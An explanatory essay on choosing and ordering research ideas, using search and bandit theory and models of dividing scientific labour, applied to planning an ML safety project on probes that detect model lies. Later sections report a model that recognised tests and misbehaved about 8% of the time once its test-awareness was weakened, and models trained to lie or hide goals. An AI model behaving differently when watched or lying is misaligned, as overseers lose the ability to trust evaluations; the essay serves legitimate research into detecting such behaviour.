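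Other changes are harder to deal with. If the boxes' contents are related, opening one gives information about the others. Weitzman thinks this is a reason to open an informative box early, but doubts that a simple rule exists for doing so. *Never-ending Search for Innovation* (2024) allows for the possibility that no project can succeed. In its model the best search may go on for ever, whereas Pandora's always ends.

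### When the rewards add up

Pandora's rule gives the wrong order for a list of ideas that address different problems, since a success with one doesn't make the others less valuable. If time is unlimited and there is no hurry, the researcher should try every idea whose expected reward exceeds its cost, and the order doesn't matter. If time is short, the best guide is the expected reward per unit of time, p × V/t. If the safe idea and the long shot take two weeks each, the safe idea yields an expected 0.8 × 10/2 = 4 a week and the long shot 0.1 × 60/2 = 3, so the safe idea should go first.

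Weber, in *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem*, derives the exact rule for jobs of known length when later rewards count for less. If a reward loses a fraction 1 − β of its value with each period of delay, jobs should go in descending order of

r × β^t / (1 − β^t)

where r is the reward for finishing the job and t is its length. When β is close to 1, this gives almost the same order as r/t.

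Many real lists lie between the two cases. A second way of solving a problem may be worth something as a check on the first, though less than it would be on its own. *A more general Pandora's rule?* (2015) examines which ways of combining rewards keep a simple rule optimal. In an example Weitzman gives, the original rule can fail because an inexpensive project with modest returns may start producing them while the search continues. Such a project can be worth doing first even if something better will probably replace it. A doctoral student who needs a publication this year might start with the safe idea for the same reason.

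### Working on ideas a little at a time

So far the researcher has finished each idea before moving on, but researchers can often work on one for a week and then switch. When any one success is enough, an idea's current chance of success per week is b × μ, where b is the belief that the idea is feasible and μ is its success rate. This chance falls as work continues without success.

Suppose idea A is feasible with probability 0.5 and, if feasible, has a success rate of 0.2 a week. Idea B is feasible with probability 0.6 and, if feasible, has a success rate of 0.1 a week. Multiplying the two numbers for each idea gives an expected success rate of 0.10 a week for A and 0.06 for B, so the researcher should begin with A. After about 4.2 weeks without success, the probability that A is feasible has fallen to 0.3 and its expected success rate to 0.06 a week, the same as B's. From then on, the researcher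 should divide the time so that the two expected rates stay equal. At first this means spending about a fifth of the time on A, because a week of work lowers A's expected rate more than a week of work lowers B's.

Comparing ideas by their current chances of success is misleading when one of them needs preparation. Suppose idea C needs six weeks to build a dataset, followed by a two-week experiment that works with probability 0.5. It has no chance of success in the first week, so a researcher who looked only one week ahead would never start it. But over the full eight weeks its chance averages 0.5/8 = 0.0625 a week, slightly higher than B's. Once the dataset exists, the chance over the remaining two weeks averages 0.5/2 = 0.25 a week, which is a strong reason to finish.

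The general solution is to score each idea by the best average rate it offers over any stretch of work, if the researcher can choose when to stop. The mathematician John Gittins proved that such a score is optimal for a large class of problems. He had been studying how to allocate effort in chemical research, and published on the subject from 1969 onwards. *Gittins-index heuristics for research planning* (1995) describes research planning as an important part of the motivation for his result.

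For an idea in its current state, the *Gittins index* is the largest achievable value of

expected discounted reward until stopping / expected discounted time until stopping

over all rules for when to stop. Another way to define it is to imagine an alternative that pays a fixed amount every period for ever. The index is the payment at which the researcher would be indifferent between starting with the idea and taking the alternative. Pandora's index is a special case.

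Mathematicians call this kind of choice a *bandit problem*, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. Suppose a researcher runs one experiment at a time and earns a reward of 1 for each success. Each method has its own unknown success probability, and before the first trial every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Weber gives the indices for when each reward loses a tenth of its value with every step of delay.

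| Record so far | Estimated chance of success | Gittins index |
|---|---|---|
| Untried | 0.50 | 0.703 |
| One failure | 0.33 | 0.500 |
| One success, two failures | 0.40 | 0.516 |
| Five successes, six failures | 0.46 | 0.516 |

An untried method has an index well above its estimated chance of success, because the researcher can keep using it if it turns out to be good and drop it if it doesn't. Someone with a method known to work 60% of the time should therefore try the new one first and return to the old one if the first trial fails. The last two indices are almost equal (0.5163 and 0.5156), but the method with only three trials is slightly ahead despite its lower estimate, because there is more left to learn about it.

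The theorem makes a problem with many ideas much easier, because the researcher can compute each index without looking at the other ideas. It assumes that

- the researcher works on exactly one idea at a time
- an idea left alone doesn't change
- work on one idea reveals nothing about the others
- the researcher knows the probabilities of each idea's possible outcomes
- rewards lose value at a constant rate, with no deadline.

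These assumptions often fail in research. Another group may publish an idea while the researcher works on something else, and returning to old code takes time. Rival approaches to a problem may all be slow for the same reason, as in Wu's model of unknown difficulty. *Gittins-index heuristics for research planning* adds that some tasks must come before others and that some routes to success skip certain tasks. The index is therefore most useful as a reason to value an idea by how good it might turn out to be and how easily the researcher can find out.

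### A bonus for little-tried options

*Upper-confidence rules* achieve a similar effect with less calculation. The researcher adds a bonus to each option's average result and picks the highest total. One common version, UCB1, scores an option as

average reward + √(2 × ln N / n)

where n is the number of times the researcher has tried the option and N is the number of trials of all options together. An untried option gets an infinite score, so the researcher tries everything once.

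Suppose a researcher has run 100 experiments, 80 with method A, which worked half the time, and 20 with method B, which worked 30% of the time. A scores 0.5 + 0.34 = 0.84 and B scores 0.3 + 0.68 = 0.98, so the researcher should try B next. If B keeps working 30% of the time, its score falls below A's after about a dozen more trials.

Unlike the Gittins index, this formula doesn't account for how much time remains to use what the researcher learns. It also suits small, repeated trials better than large projects, since trying six two-month ideas just once each would take a year. For ideas of that size, a rough substitute is to rank each one by the top of its plausible range instead of its best estimate. This favours vague ideas, whose flaws nobody has found yet, so it's sensible to run a small pilot before committing to one.

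### How protein laboratories chose

Ran Zhuo's *Navigating the Exploitation-Exploration Tradeoff* (September 2025 version) examines how research groups choose between many projects. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) spent $1.3 billion between 2000 and 2015 on laboratories that worked out the three-dimensional structures of proteins. The laboratories recorded 961,260 trials on 335,553 proteins, with each protein counted as a project. About 98% of trials failed, often for unpredictable reasons, and a second success on the same protein was worth almost nothing.

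Zhuo studied the daily choices of the four largest laboratories from 2005 onwards. The laboratories had used machine learning to predict which proteins were likely to succeed, so Zhuo rebuilt those predictions using only the results available each day. Zhuo then compared ten decision rules. One always chose the trial with the highest expected reward, while others added some form of exploration.

A version of UCB1 best fitted the choices at all four laboratories. It gave a bonus to proteins with few trials and a penalty to those the laboratory hadn't tried recently. When Zhuo fitted it to earlier years and tested it on later ones, it gave the trials that took place an average probability of 73–87%, and other possible trials less than 1%. This doesn't show that anybody used the formula, and people involved in the programme described the choices as informal, though guided by past results.

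Zhuo then simulated other rules. The Joint Center for Structural Genomics in California could have gained up to 28% more reward by trying each new protein once and then always choosing the option with the highest expected reward. This is weak evidence for exploration, because the same rule without the first trial would have gained about 25%. The laboratory seems to have explored too much, or in the wrong way.

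At the other three laboratories, the rule inferred from their behaviour beat every alternative in that comparison. Two of these laboratories would have earned about a third as much by always choosing the highest expected reward. The records of the fourth, in New York, contain so many misordered or missing dates that its results deserve little weight.

Better predictions could have helped more than a better rule. If each trial's chance of success had been known exactly, always choosing the highest expected reward would have raised the Californian laboratory's total by 78% and roughly doubled the totals at two others. When Zhuo added large errors to the predictions, this advantage disappeared at some laboratories, while rules with an exploration bonus held up better. So a researcher with good forecasts needs to explore less, but the evidence on researchers' forecasting suggests that few have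 good forecasts.

These gains are simulated and depend on a model of which trials would have succeeded. Zhuo trained that model on the trials that took place, which the laboratories had not chosen at random. The measure of reward also comes from the laboratories' choices, assuming that the best-fitting rule describes those choices correctly. This measure may not match the structures' scientific value.

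The setting also differs from most research. The NIH managed the list of proteins, so the study doesn't show how to find good ideas. Trials were short and standardised, and the laboratories could run dozens a day. Each new structure counted separately, so the rewards added up. A researcher choosing between five ways to solve one problem can learn from the study that estimates need some protection against error, but not how large the bonus should be.

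### Steps that no estimate would favour

The AI researchers Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman object to choosing work by how likely it is to reach a goal. In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), they argue that the steps leading to an ambitious achievement usually don't resemble it. The first electronic computers used vacuum tubes, but the people who developed the tubes weren't trying to build computers. Someone trying to build a computer a century earlier would have had no reason to work on vacuum tubes.

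Their favourite evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing which ones the computer should vary. One visitor started with a picture that looked like an alien's face and ended up with a car after the eyes became wheels. Someone trying to breed a car would have rejected the face at once.

Lehman and Stanley had also tested the idea in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011). A computer program evolved controllers for a simulated robot in mazes with tempting dead ends. When the program selected the controllers that finished nearest the exit, it solved the harder maze in 3 of 40 runs. When it ignored the exit and selected those that finished somewhere new, it solved the same maze in 39 of 40.

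An exploration bonus partly answers this objection, because it stops a researcher from dismissing an option after one bad result or a poor first estimate. Under UCB1, even the alien's face would get one trial. But that trial would show a picture that looks nothing like a car, and more trials would confirm it. The bonus only helps a researcher gather more evidence about how well an option serves the goal, and that evidence would miss the face's value, which lay entirely in the pictures it led to.

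A researcher who knows roughly where such steps might lead can calculate a value for them. Beyhaghi and Cai describe a version of Pandora's problem in which some boxes become available only after others have been opened. If each box depends directly on at most one other, so that the constraints form a tree, a suitably adjusted index is still optimal.

Suppose a side project costs 2 and produces nothing useful itself, but has a 0.1 chance of revealing a new idea. That idea would cost 5 and be worth 100 with probability 0.5. The side project's index is the z for which

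0.1 × (0.5 × (100 − z) − 5) = 2

which gives z = 50. It should therefore go ahead of the long shot in the earlier table, whose index was 40. A researcher who judged the side project only by its own result would give it no value at all.

This answer works when somebody can name the later idea, or at least has a record of how often similar side projects led to something. It doesn't help with steps whose use nobody has imagined, which are the ones Stanley and Lehman have in mind.

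Their alternative is to follow what is new and interesting. The case for it relies heavily on successes that people noticed afterwards. Vacuum tubes led to computers, but many other interesting inventions led nowhere, and a fair test would count those too. The maze is a better test because it includes the failures. But the robot could finish in only a limited number of noticeably different places, so a search for new ones would eventually reach the exit. Research has far more directions, and most new ones don't lead to a given goal.

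Stanley and Lehman accept that objectives work well for modest goals, where the researcher can already see most of the steps. An index is reasonable for choosing among five specified ways to stop a model from flattering its users. It is much less useful for judging which curiosities might matter in twenty years, so a researcher who cares about such distant goals has reason to keep some time for work they would never choose using the index.

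## Dividing a team's or a field's effort

A lone researcher has to split their time between rival ideas, but a group can work on several at once. If everyone in the group ranked the ideas by the same index and chose the top one, they would all work on the same idea. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, argues that this can be bad for the group even when everyone has judged the ideas correctly.

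Kitcher imagines chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray photographs, or they can guess and build models. Everybody agrees that X-rays give any one chemist the better chance, so everybody uses X-rays. If only model-building would work, nobody finds the structure.

Suppose ten researchers face two approaches, exactly one of which is right. It is A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and n people working on the right approach succeed with probability 1 − e^(−0.3n) (the numbers here and in the later examples are invented). If n of the ten work on A, the chance that the group succeeds is

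0.7 × (1 − e^(−0.3n)) + 0.3 × (1 − e^(−0.3 × (10 − n)))

The group's chance of success is about 0.67 if all ten people work on A, and about 0.79 if six work on A and four on B. The tenth person on A adds only 1.2 percentage points to that chance, whereas the first person on B adds 7.8.

The group can find the best split by placing people one at a time wherever the next person adds most. The first three go to A and the fourth to B. The rest then alternate between A and B, so six people end up on A and four on B.

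### How quickly extra people stop helping

In Kitcher's general version, N people choose between approaches with probabilities p1 and p2, and k measures how quickly an approach responds to extra people. The best number to put on the first approach is

n = (k × N + ln p1 − ln p2) / (2k)

or everyone, if the formula gives more than N. In the example it gives 6.4.

With k = 0.3, each extra person on an approach adds 74% as much as the one before. With k = 0.1, each adds 90% as much, so there is less reason to leave A, and the formula gives 9.2.

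| People on A and B | Chance of success, k = 0.3 | Chance of success, k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 0.665 | 0.442 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.731 | 0.444 |
| 8 and 2 | 0.772 | 0.440 |
| 7 and 3 | 0.792 | 0.430 |
| 6 and 4 | 0.794 | 0.415 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.777 | 0.393 |

A larger group should divide more evenly. With k = 0.1, thirty people should split about 19 to 11.

Dividing the group also protects it against a wrong estimate. If A's true probability is 0.5 instead of the estimated 0.7, a six-four split succeeds with probability 0.77, compared with 0.48 for putting all ten on A. If it is 0.9, the split does slightly worse, at 0.82 compared with 0.86.

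Sometimes an approach makes little progress until enough people work on it. For this case Kitcher uses an S-shaped curve. If an approach needs m people to reach its full potential, n people on the right approach (up to m) succeed with probability

(3n² − 2n³/m) / m²

Suppose there are twenty researchers and m is 5. If everyone works on A, the group succeeds with probability 0.70. Moving one person to B raises this only to 0.73, but moving three raises it to 0.89. A small team considering a second approach of this kind should assign several people to it or none.

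Some people can work on B even if everyone agrees that A is more likely to be right. Kitcher's example is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysical arguments seemed to show that moving the continents would take impossibly large forces, but Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept working on the theory. Kitcher thinks this was better for geology than if they had given up too. He says the same of Joseph Priestley, who was wrong, and who held on to the phlogiston theory of burning long after most chemists had abandoned it. A team whose members disagree may therefore get a reasonable division of labour without planning one.

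### Working in parallel or one after another

A group can also try one approach first and turn to the other only if it fails. This usually takes less work but more time.

Suppose each of two independent approaches would take one person 10 weeks and work with probability 0.5. One person trying them in turn, and stopping if the first works, would take 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 15 weeks on average. Two people working in parallel would finish in 10 weeks but do 20 person-weeks of work. Working in parallel therefore saves 5 weeks on average and adds 5 person-weeks of work. If each approach had only a 0.1 chance of working, it would save 9 weeks and add only 1 person-week, because the group would probably have needed the second attempt anyway.

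Parallel work looks worse if the group would have learned something from the first attempt. Suppose that seeing why the first approach failed would raise the second one's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.7. The group then succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85 if it works in sequence, but only 0.75 if it works in parallel. If success is worth 40 weeks of work, this difference of 0.10 is worth 4 weeks. Parallel work also takes 5 extra weeks of work, so the total loss is 9 weeks. It is then justified only if avoiding a week of delay is worth more than 1.8 weeks of work to the group.

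The economist Richard Nelson analysed this choice in a 1961 paper on parallel research and development. He favoured developing several designs side by side when the advance sought is large, a team can learn a lot from early prototypes, and building a few prototypes costs little compared with the finished system. The team builds the prototypes in parallel, then puts its resources into the best design.

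For example, suppose each design is equally likely to be worth 10 weeks or 30, a pilot shows which, and the team must continue with a design it has piloted. With one pilot, the chosen design is worth 20 weeks on average. A second pilot adds 5 weeks to that average, a third 2.5 and a fourth 1.25. If each pilot takes 2 weeks of work, the team should run three, because the fourth would add less than the time it takes.

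In *Managing Multiple Research Projects*, Francetich (2015) works out when to start a second project related to the first. For instance, a researcher with a conjecture can look for a proof while an assistant looks for a counterexample. Only one of them can succeed, so failing to find a proof for a while makes a counterexample more likely.

In this model, the right project keeps producing successes at a known average rate, and each project has a fixed running cost per year. Suppose the right project produces an average of one success a year, each success is worth 1, running a project costs 0.4 a year, and the discount rate is 10% a year. It is then best to run both projects whenever the probability that the first is the right one is between 0.29 and 0.71. If that probability starts at 0.8, the researcher should run the first project alone, then add the second after about six months without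 success. They should keep running the first because it is still more likely to be the right one.

If projects are expensive and the researcher is impatient, they should start only if they are confident in one project, and work only on that one. If it keeps failing, they should give up rather than try the other.

The best plan also changes if nobody can tell which project produced a success, because running both then gives no information about which one to keep. With the numbers above, the researcher should run only one at a time. A team has this problem when it changes its training data and training method in the same experiment, and can avoid it by testing each change in a separate run.

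Francetich assumes that one of the two projects must be right, so the researcher adds projects and doesn't drop them. In most research, both projects could fail, and the failure of one can be a reason to doubt the other.

### What people gain from joining a crowd

A manager can assign four people to approach B, but in most research fields researchers choose their own approach. Kitcher asks what would happen if they cared only about winning a prize, and everyone using the successful approach had an equal chance of winning it.

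If k = 0.3 and all ten researchers work on A, each has a 6.7% chance of winning the prize. One person can raise their chance to 7.8% by moving to B. After that nobody gains by moving, because each person on A has a 7.3% chance and a second person on B would have 6.8%. The group settles with nine people on A and one on B, and succeeds with probability 0.73. This is higher than the 0.67 it would get if everyone chose the likelier approach, but lower than the 0.79 from the best split.

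Too many people stay on A because part of each person's chance of winning the prize comes at their colleagues' expense. The ninth person on A has a 7.3% chance of the prize but raises the group's chance of success by only 1.6 percentage points. As the second person on B, they would raise it by 5.8 points. Kitcher shows that prize-seekers can come very close to the best split when adding people quickly raises an approach's chance of success and the two approaches are almost equally promising.

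If an approach needs a critical mass, researchers competing for a prize can get stuck on another approach because nobody gains by switching alone. In the example with twenty researchers, each has a 3.5% chance of the prize while everyone works on A. A researcher who moved to B alone would have a 3.1% chance, but if three moved together, each would have a 6.5% chance. Kitcher concludes that laboratory directors can help by taking their whole group with them when they switch.

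Science has roughly this kind of reward in the *priority rule*, which gives credit to the first person to make a discovery and little or none to later ones. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Michael Strevens explains the rule as a way of dividing researchers efficiently among research programmes. The rule suits problems where a second success adds little to the first. According to Rubin and Schneider (2021), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, the basic idea is that scientists weigh a programme's chance of success against the credit they could expect from success. More scientists join the promising programmes, but they don't all join the same one. If the community rewarded effort instead, a researcher would have less reason to leave a crowded programme.

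Strevens's later paper *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013) considers several reasons why far too many researchers might join one programme. Crowding discourages newcomers, but it can't fully correct a shared bias in favour of that programme. Suppose all ten prize-seekers believe that A has a 0.9 chance of being right when the true figure is 0.7. Each then expects an 8.6% chance of winning the prize by working on A and a 2.6% chance by working alone on B, so nobody moves and the group's chance of success is back to 0.67. A manager who shared the mistake would still put one person on B.

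Rubin and Schneider object that Strevens treats credit as given by the whole community, when in practice it builds up as individuals hear about a result and attach a name to it. For example, James Sakoda published a checkerboard model of segregation before Thomas Schelling did, and Schelling's version is a special case of Sakoda's, but researchers call the model Schelling's. Rubin and Schneider's model suggests that credit can accumulate with people who are already well placed, and that the priority rule can move the division of labour away from the best one. The lone researcher on B has less reason to work on it if somebody better known is likely to get the credit.

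Kitcher's example also assumes that everyone can recognise a correct answer. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, argues that the case for the priority rule depends on findings being replicable, but that the rule discourages replication. When a first success might be a fluke, a second group working on the same approach is more useful than Kitcher's formula implies.

*The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1987) shows that rewarding only the winner can also make rivals choose projects that are too similar. Each team wants to be the one that solves the problem, while society benefits whichever team does. Suppose two teams use the same approach, which has a 0.5 probability of working for both and otherwise works for neither. Success is worth 40 weeks, split equally if both succeed, so each team expects 0.5 × 20 = 10 weeks. If one team switched to an independent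 approach that was just as likely to work, the chance that at least one succeeds would rise from 0.5 to 0.75, a gain of 10 weeks for society. Each team would then expect 0.25 × 40 + 0.25 × 20 = 15 weeks.

The team that switches therefore gets only half of the benefit, and its rival gets the other half without switching. If learning the new approach takes 7 weeks, neither team will do it. Competition for a prize keeps some people away from a crowded approach, but by this argument usually too few.

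Funding can distort the choice even without a rival. Wu extends the model of a problem of unknown difficulty to an entrepreneur who needs an investor's money and keeps only a share of any success. The entrepreneur spends too long on each approach and tries new ones too rarely, even though both want success as soon as possible and the entrepreneur doesn't slack.

A small example shows why this might happen. Suppose the entrepreneur needs 4 weeks to come up with a new approach, which would raise the chance of a success worth 40 weeks by 0.15. The new approach is then worth 6 weeks, more than the 4 weeks needed to find it. But an entrepreneur who keeps half of the reward would gain only 3 weeks, less than the 4 weeks spent, and so carries on with the old approach. A doctoral student is in a similar position if they must learn a new method alone but will share the credit with a supervisor.

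The investor can offer the entrepreneur a larger share, but then keeps less. Wu finds that if both sides knew how hard the problem was, the entrepreneur's share should start high and fall over time. New approaches tried early are especially valuable because they keep raising the chance of success later. When the difficulty is unknown, both sides grow more pessimistic as time passes without success, and the investor becomes willing to give up more to keep the search going. The best share can therefore rise at some times and fall at others, and the contract may reward early failure. These results describe an idealised contract, and Wu doesn't test them on real investors.

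### How far to go from what is known

A field also divides its effort among different questions. Carnehl and Schneider's *A Quest for Knowledge* (2021) places all questions on a line, with similar questions close together. Answers vary randomly along the line, so a known answer is a better guide to nearby questions than to distant ones. Each discovery helps people make decisions about the question it answers and about neighbouring questions.

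Let q be the distance at which a single known answer stops being any use as a guide. If a researcher answers a question at distance d beyond the edge of existing knowledge, the model's formulas imply that the value of knowledge rises by

d − d² / (6q)

for distances up to 4q. The gain is 0.83q for a question at distance q, and it peaks at 1.5q for a question at distance 3q. For an extremely distant question it falls to q. An answer very close to existing knowledge mostly repeats what people could already guess, while a very distant one leaves a gap in the middle where no known answer helps.

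Searching for an answer is harder when existing knowledge gives little guidance. Carnehl and Schneider find that researchers therefore choose questions that are too narrow and also fail too often. These questions are too close to existing knowledge to add the most immediate value or to be the best starting point for later work.

A researcher can reasonably choose a nearer question, because a distant one takes more effort. The stronger argument for distant questions is that answering them helps later researchers. After somebody answers a distant question (a "moonshot"), others can work on the questions between that answer and what was already known, and they make more discoveries, and more valuable ones, as a result. The first researcher does the extra work but receives little of this benefit, so a funder may have to pay for the moonshot. In the model, this is worthwhile if the funder is patient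 and research takes neither very little effort nor a great deal.

The result depends on later researchers being able to connect the moonshot to earlier knowledge. This is always possible on a line, but a real finding can be so isolated that nobody follows it up.

### Judging the division of effort in ML safety

If a survey of ML safety found nine researchers on one agenda for every one on another, that alone wouldn't show that the field had neglected the second. In the table above, nine and one is the best split if k is 0.1. If k is 0.3, it lowers the chance of success by 6 percentage points compared with six and four.

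The conclusion also depends on whether the agendas are rivals. A split that is reasonable for rival agendas can be a serious mistake if the field needs both agendas to succeed, for example one to detect deception and one to train it out. If both are sound and k = 0.3, five researchers on each gives a 0.60 chance that both succeed, while nine on one and one on the other gives only 0.24.

Headcounts can also make a field look more diverse than it is. If ten agendas all assume that researchers will be able to read a model's goals from its internal activations, they may all fail together, even if people are spread evenly across them. Grant counts leave out what AI companies spend on their own staff and computing, and they give little weight to cheap theoretical work that may occupy many people.

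The counts can show that almost nobody is working on an agenda. If informed people think that agenda has a reasonable chance of success and one person could make progress on it alone, the next researcher probably adds more there than on a crowded agenda. Changes over time are harder to interpret. Google DeepMind's move away from sparse autoencoders would show up in a survey as a decline in the method, but it may have improved how the field divided its work.

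To find out whether effort is misallocated, a funder needs to estimate how much one more person would add to each agenda. The number of people already working on an agenda and its overall importance aren't enough to determine this. Researchers who have worked on two agendas are well placed to compare them, though they may favour the one they chose to stay with.

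## Planning an ML safety project

An ML safety project is meant to make AI systems less dangerous, but a method can work exactly as planned without doing that. The project's plan therefore needs some parts that researchers in other fields can often leave out.

### Parts that are easy to leave off the list

The result has to matter to somebody who can act on it. For example, a probe that reads a model's activations might lead to a conference paper without changing how any company trains, tests or monitors its models. A researcher can list relevance as one part of the project and ask whether a particular developer would do something differently if all the other parts worked.

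The answer depends on how the developer would use the result. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study of lie detectors for language models from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes two hopes for them. The "weak hope" is that a detector will be one of several tools for auditing a model, which requires only moderate accuracy. The "strong hope" is that it will support claims such as a 95% chance that a model doesn't believe it has a certain goal. The researcher has to choose one of these uses before a probability of relevance means much.

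A project can also succeed on its own measure but miss the property the researcher cares about. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a guide from Google DeepMind's interpretability team to choosing projects, describes an example. Anthropic's existing tests found no misaligned behaviour in its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model had become good at recognising tests and behaved well in them. When Anthropic researchers weakened the model's internal signal that it was being tested, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time.

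Probes can also fail to track the property they are meant to measure. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But the lies in all three subjects followed the same template, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise the template. Finding a measure that tracks the property is therefore a separate part of the project, with its own chance of failing.

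Results on today's models may not hold for later ones. A researcher can partly check this by setting aside one newer model and some unfamiliar settings during development, then testing on them at the end. Any remaining doubt reduces the expected value of success. If a result has a 0.6 chance of holding for the next generation of models, and would be useful only there, its expected value is 40% lower than if it were certain to hold.

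A negative result can be valuable too, because people may otherwise rely on a safeguard that doesn't work. An earlier team had reported a probe that caught at least 96% of lies while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary answers. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the code that set the alarm threshold, and correcting it reduced the share of lies caught to 73.2%. A developer who trusted the original figure would have expected to miss at most one lie in 25, but would have missed more than one in four. A negative result is a separate possible outcome, with its own probability and value. The project doesn't need one to succeed, so its probability shouldn't be multiplied with the probabilities that the project's parts succeed.

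### A probe for known falsehoods

Suppose a researcher wants to build a probe that detects when a model outputs a statement it represents as false. The probabilities and times in this example are invented.

| Part | Chance of success | Days | Failure ratio per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance: the result would change a developer's practice | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Behaviour: existing models state such falsehoods | 0.6 | 3 | 0.133 |
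| Probe: it beats a simple baseline on stand-in labels | 0.5 | 4 | 0.125 |
| Labels: the researcher can make trustworthy ones | 0.7 | 5 | 0.06 |
| Transfer: the probe works in new settings | 0.4 | 6 | 0.10 |

To check relevance, the researcher spends a day asking people who monitor models what they would do with such a probe, given a plausible error rate and compute requirement. If they show only polite interest, the idea fails the check. Compute may matter as much as accuracy. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which describes using probes to spot requests for help with cyberattacks, points out that probes need far less compute than a second language model, because the monitored model has already computed the activations.

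To elicit the behaviour, the researcher collects questions that a model reliably answers correctly, then looks for pressures that make it answer differently. The researcher gets the stand-in labels by telling a model to lie, which is quick but artificial. The baseline is to ask the model whether it told the truth.

Trustworthy labels are harder to make because the researcher has to know what the model believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) show in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that an apparent lie can easily be something else. One common test casts the model as a secret service agent with a possible security breach to hide from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a story. When the team told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, they found it very hard to persuade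 it otherwise, so it may have come to believe them. And a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may only have learned an automatic response to the name.

The invented project targets known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent, an approach Smith and colleagues considered. Examples of known falsehoods are easier to produce, but Smith and colleagues found that role-play, changed beliefs and reflexes cause similar problems.

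The last part tests the probe on longer conversations, unfamiliar topics and a newer model. The probes for Gemini failed on long inputs when their training data contained only short ones. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), which retested eight earlier probes, reports that a probe trained on plain true and false statements can perform poorly on chat.

In the order of the table, the project takes

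1 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.15 × 5 + 0.105 × 6 = 5.1 days

on average. If the researcher checks relevance last, it takes

3 + 0.6 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.21 × 6 + 0.084 × 1 = 8.2 days.

The chance that all five parts succeed is 4.2% in either order. A researcher who kept starting projects like this would need about 121 days per success if they checked relevance first and 196 if they checked it last. If they never checked, they would need about 194 days per relevant success, so checking last is slightly slower than not checking at all.

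Half of these projects end on the first day and 70% within four days. About one in ten reaches the final test, which is more likely to fail (6.3% of all attempts) than to succeed (4.2%). If a failure at that stage would be worth 40 days of work, perhaps because it stops developers from relying on similar probes, counting it adds 2.5 days to the average value of an attempt. Success then has to be worth about 61 days, instead of 121, for the project to break even. An unexplained failure on stand-in labels would be worth much less because the test was weaker.

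Some parts of the project depend on others. The researcher can't label falsehoods before finding some, and can't test the probe in new settings without a probe and trustworthy labels. The relevance check and the first probe don't depend on any other part.

The transfer test has a higher failure ratio than the labelling, so without these constraints it would come first, and the average would fall to 4.9 days. But high accuracy on doubtful labels would be weak evidence that the probe works. Together, the labelling and the transfer test take 9.2 days on average and fail with probability 0.72, or 0.078 per day, so they belong after the first probe. Building that probe before looking for the behaviour would add only 0.05 days, so the researcher can start with whichever is more convenient.

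### When to stop and when to try again

The researcher should write the stopping rule before starting, while they have no results to defend. For this project it might be to stop unless

- at least one developer can name a decision that the probe would change, and the error rates it would need
- at least two models state falsehoods on 50 or more questions that they answer correctly without pressure
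- the first probe catches at least 10 percentage points more falsehoods than asking the model does, with both wrongly flagging 1% of honest answers
- two people labelling separately agree on 90% of cases, and the model returns to the true answer when the pressure is gone
- the probe meets the developer's error rates in the new settings and on the newer model.

If any part takes one and a half times as long as planned, the researcher should estimate its remaining time again before continuing.

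A failure needn't always end the project, because a second attempt can use the parts that have already worked. Suppose a second attempt at a part takes as long as the first, and the alternative is to start new projects of the same kind, at 121 days per success. The second attempt is then worthwhile if its chance of working is above the figure in this table.

| Part that failed | Chance that a second attempt needs |
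|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.50 |
| Behaviour | 0.36 |
| Probe | 0.16 |
| Labels | 0.12 |
| Transfer | 0.05 |

The figure for the transfer test is low because the researcher would be only six days of work away from a success. A new project would have to repeat the earlier steps, so favouring the current one isn't sunk-cost bias. But the same probe, trained again on the same data, might have less than a 5% chance. Another attempt is justified if the researcher finds a likely cause of the failure and a change that addresses it, or discovers that a bug ruined the test. If the relevance check fails, the researcher needs a different use for the probe or a different developer, rather than a better probe.

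### A real failure and a second attempt

Cooney and colleagues had to check the labels before they could test any detector. They examined seven families of *model organisms*, models that researchers deliberately train to have some flaw, and found little evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. This made earlier results, good or bad, hard to interpret.

They therefore trained 13 models of their own. One believed that the user was female but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. It chose feminine endings when translating a sentence into French. The team confirmed the beliefs by reading the reasoning each model wrote before answering, and tested some of them with indirect questions like the translation.

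Two probes had balanced accuracies of 0.85 and 0.81 on models that had only been instructed to lie, but 0.52 and 0.65 on the models trained to lie. Balanced accuracy is the average of a probe's accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest answers, so guessing gives 0.5. A researcher who had tested the probes only with stand-in labels would have reported that they worked.

The team then gave an ordinary model the instructions they had used to create the gender organisms. The team's new probe, which had fallen to 0.65 on the trained models, scored 0.85 on the ordinary one. This suggests the training, rather than the kind of lie, had caused the drop. The older probe stayed near chance. Cooney and colleagues suggested training detectors on more varied examples and reading more than one layer of the model.

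Four months later, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) reported in *Telling FIBS* on probes that read several layers and many words at once, trained on up to 152,980 transcripts. They tested the probes on eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from the earlier study. For the typical model, their most flexible probe had a 90.8% chance of scoring a random lie above a random honest answer. Both earlier probes had reached 75% on the same measure, with a slightly different set of models. The second attempt was clearly worthwhile, but the data and the design both changed, so the comparison can't show which helped more.

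Asking the model whether it had told the truth, and comparing its probabilities for "yes" and "no", did just as well, at 91.3%. So for hidden goals, the probe would have failed the plan's requirement to beat a simple baseline.

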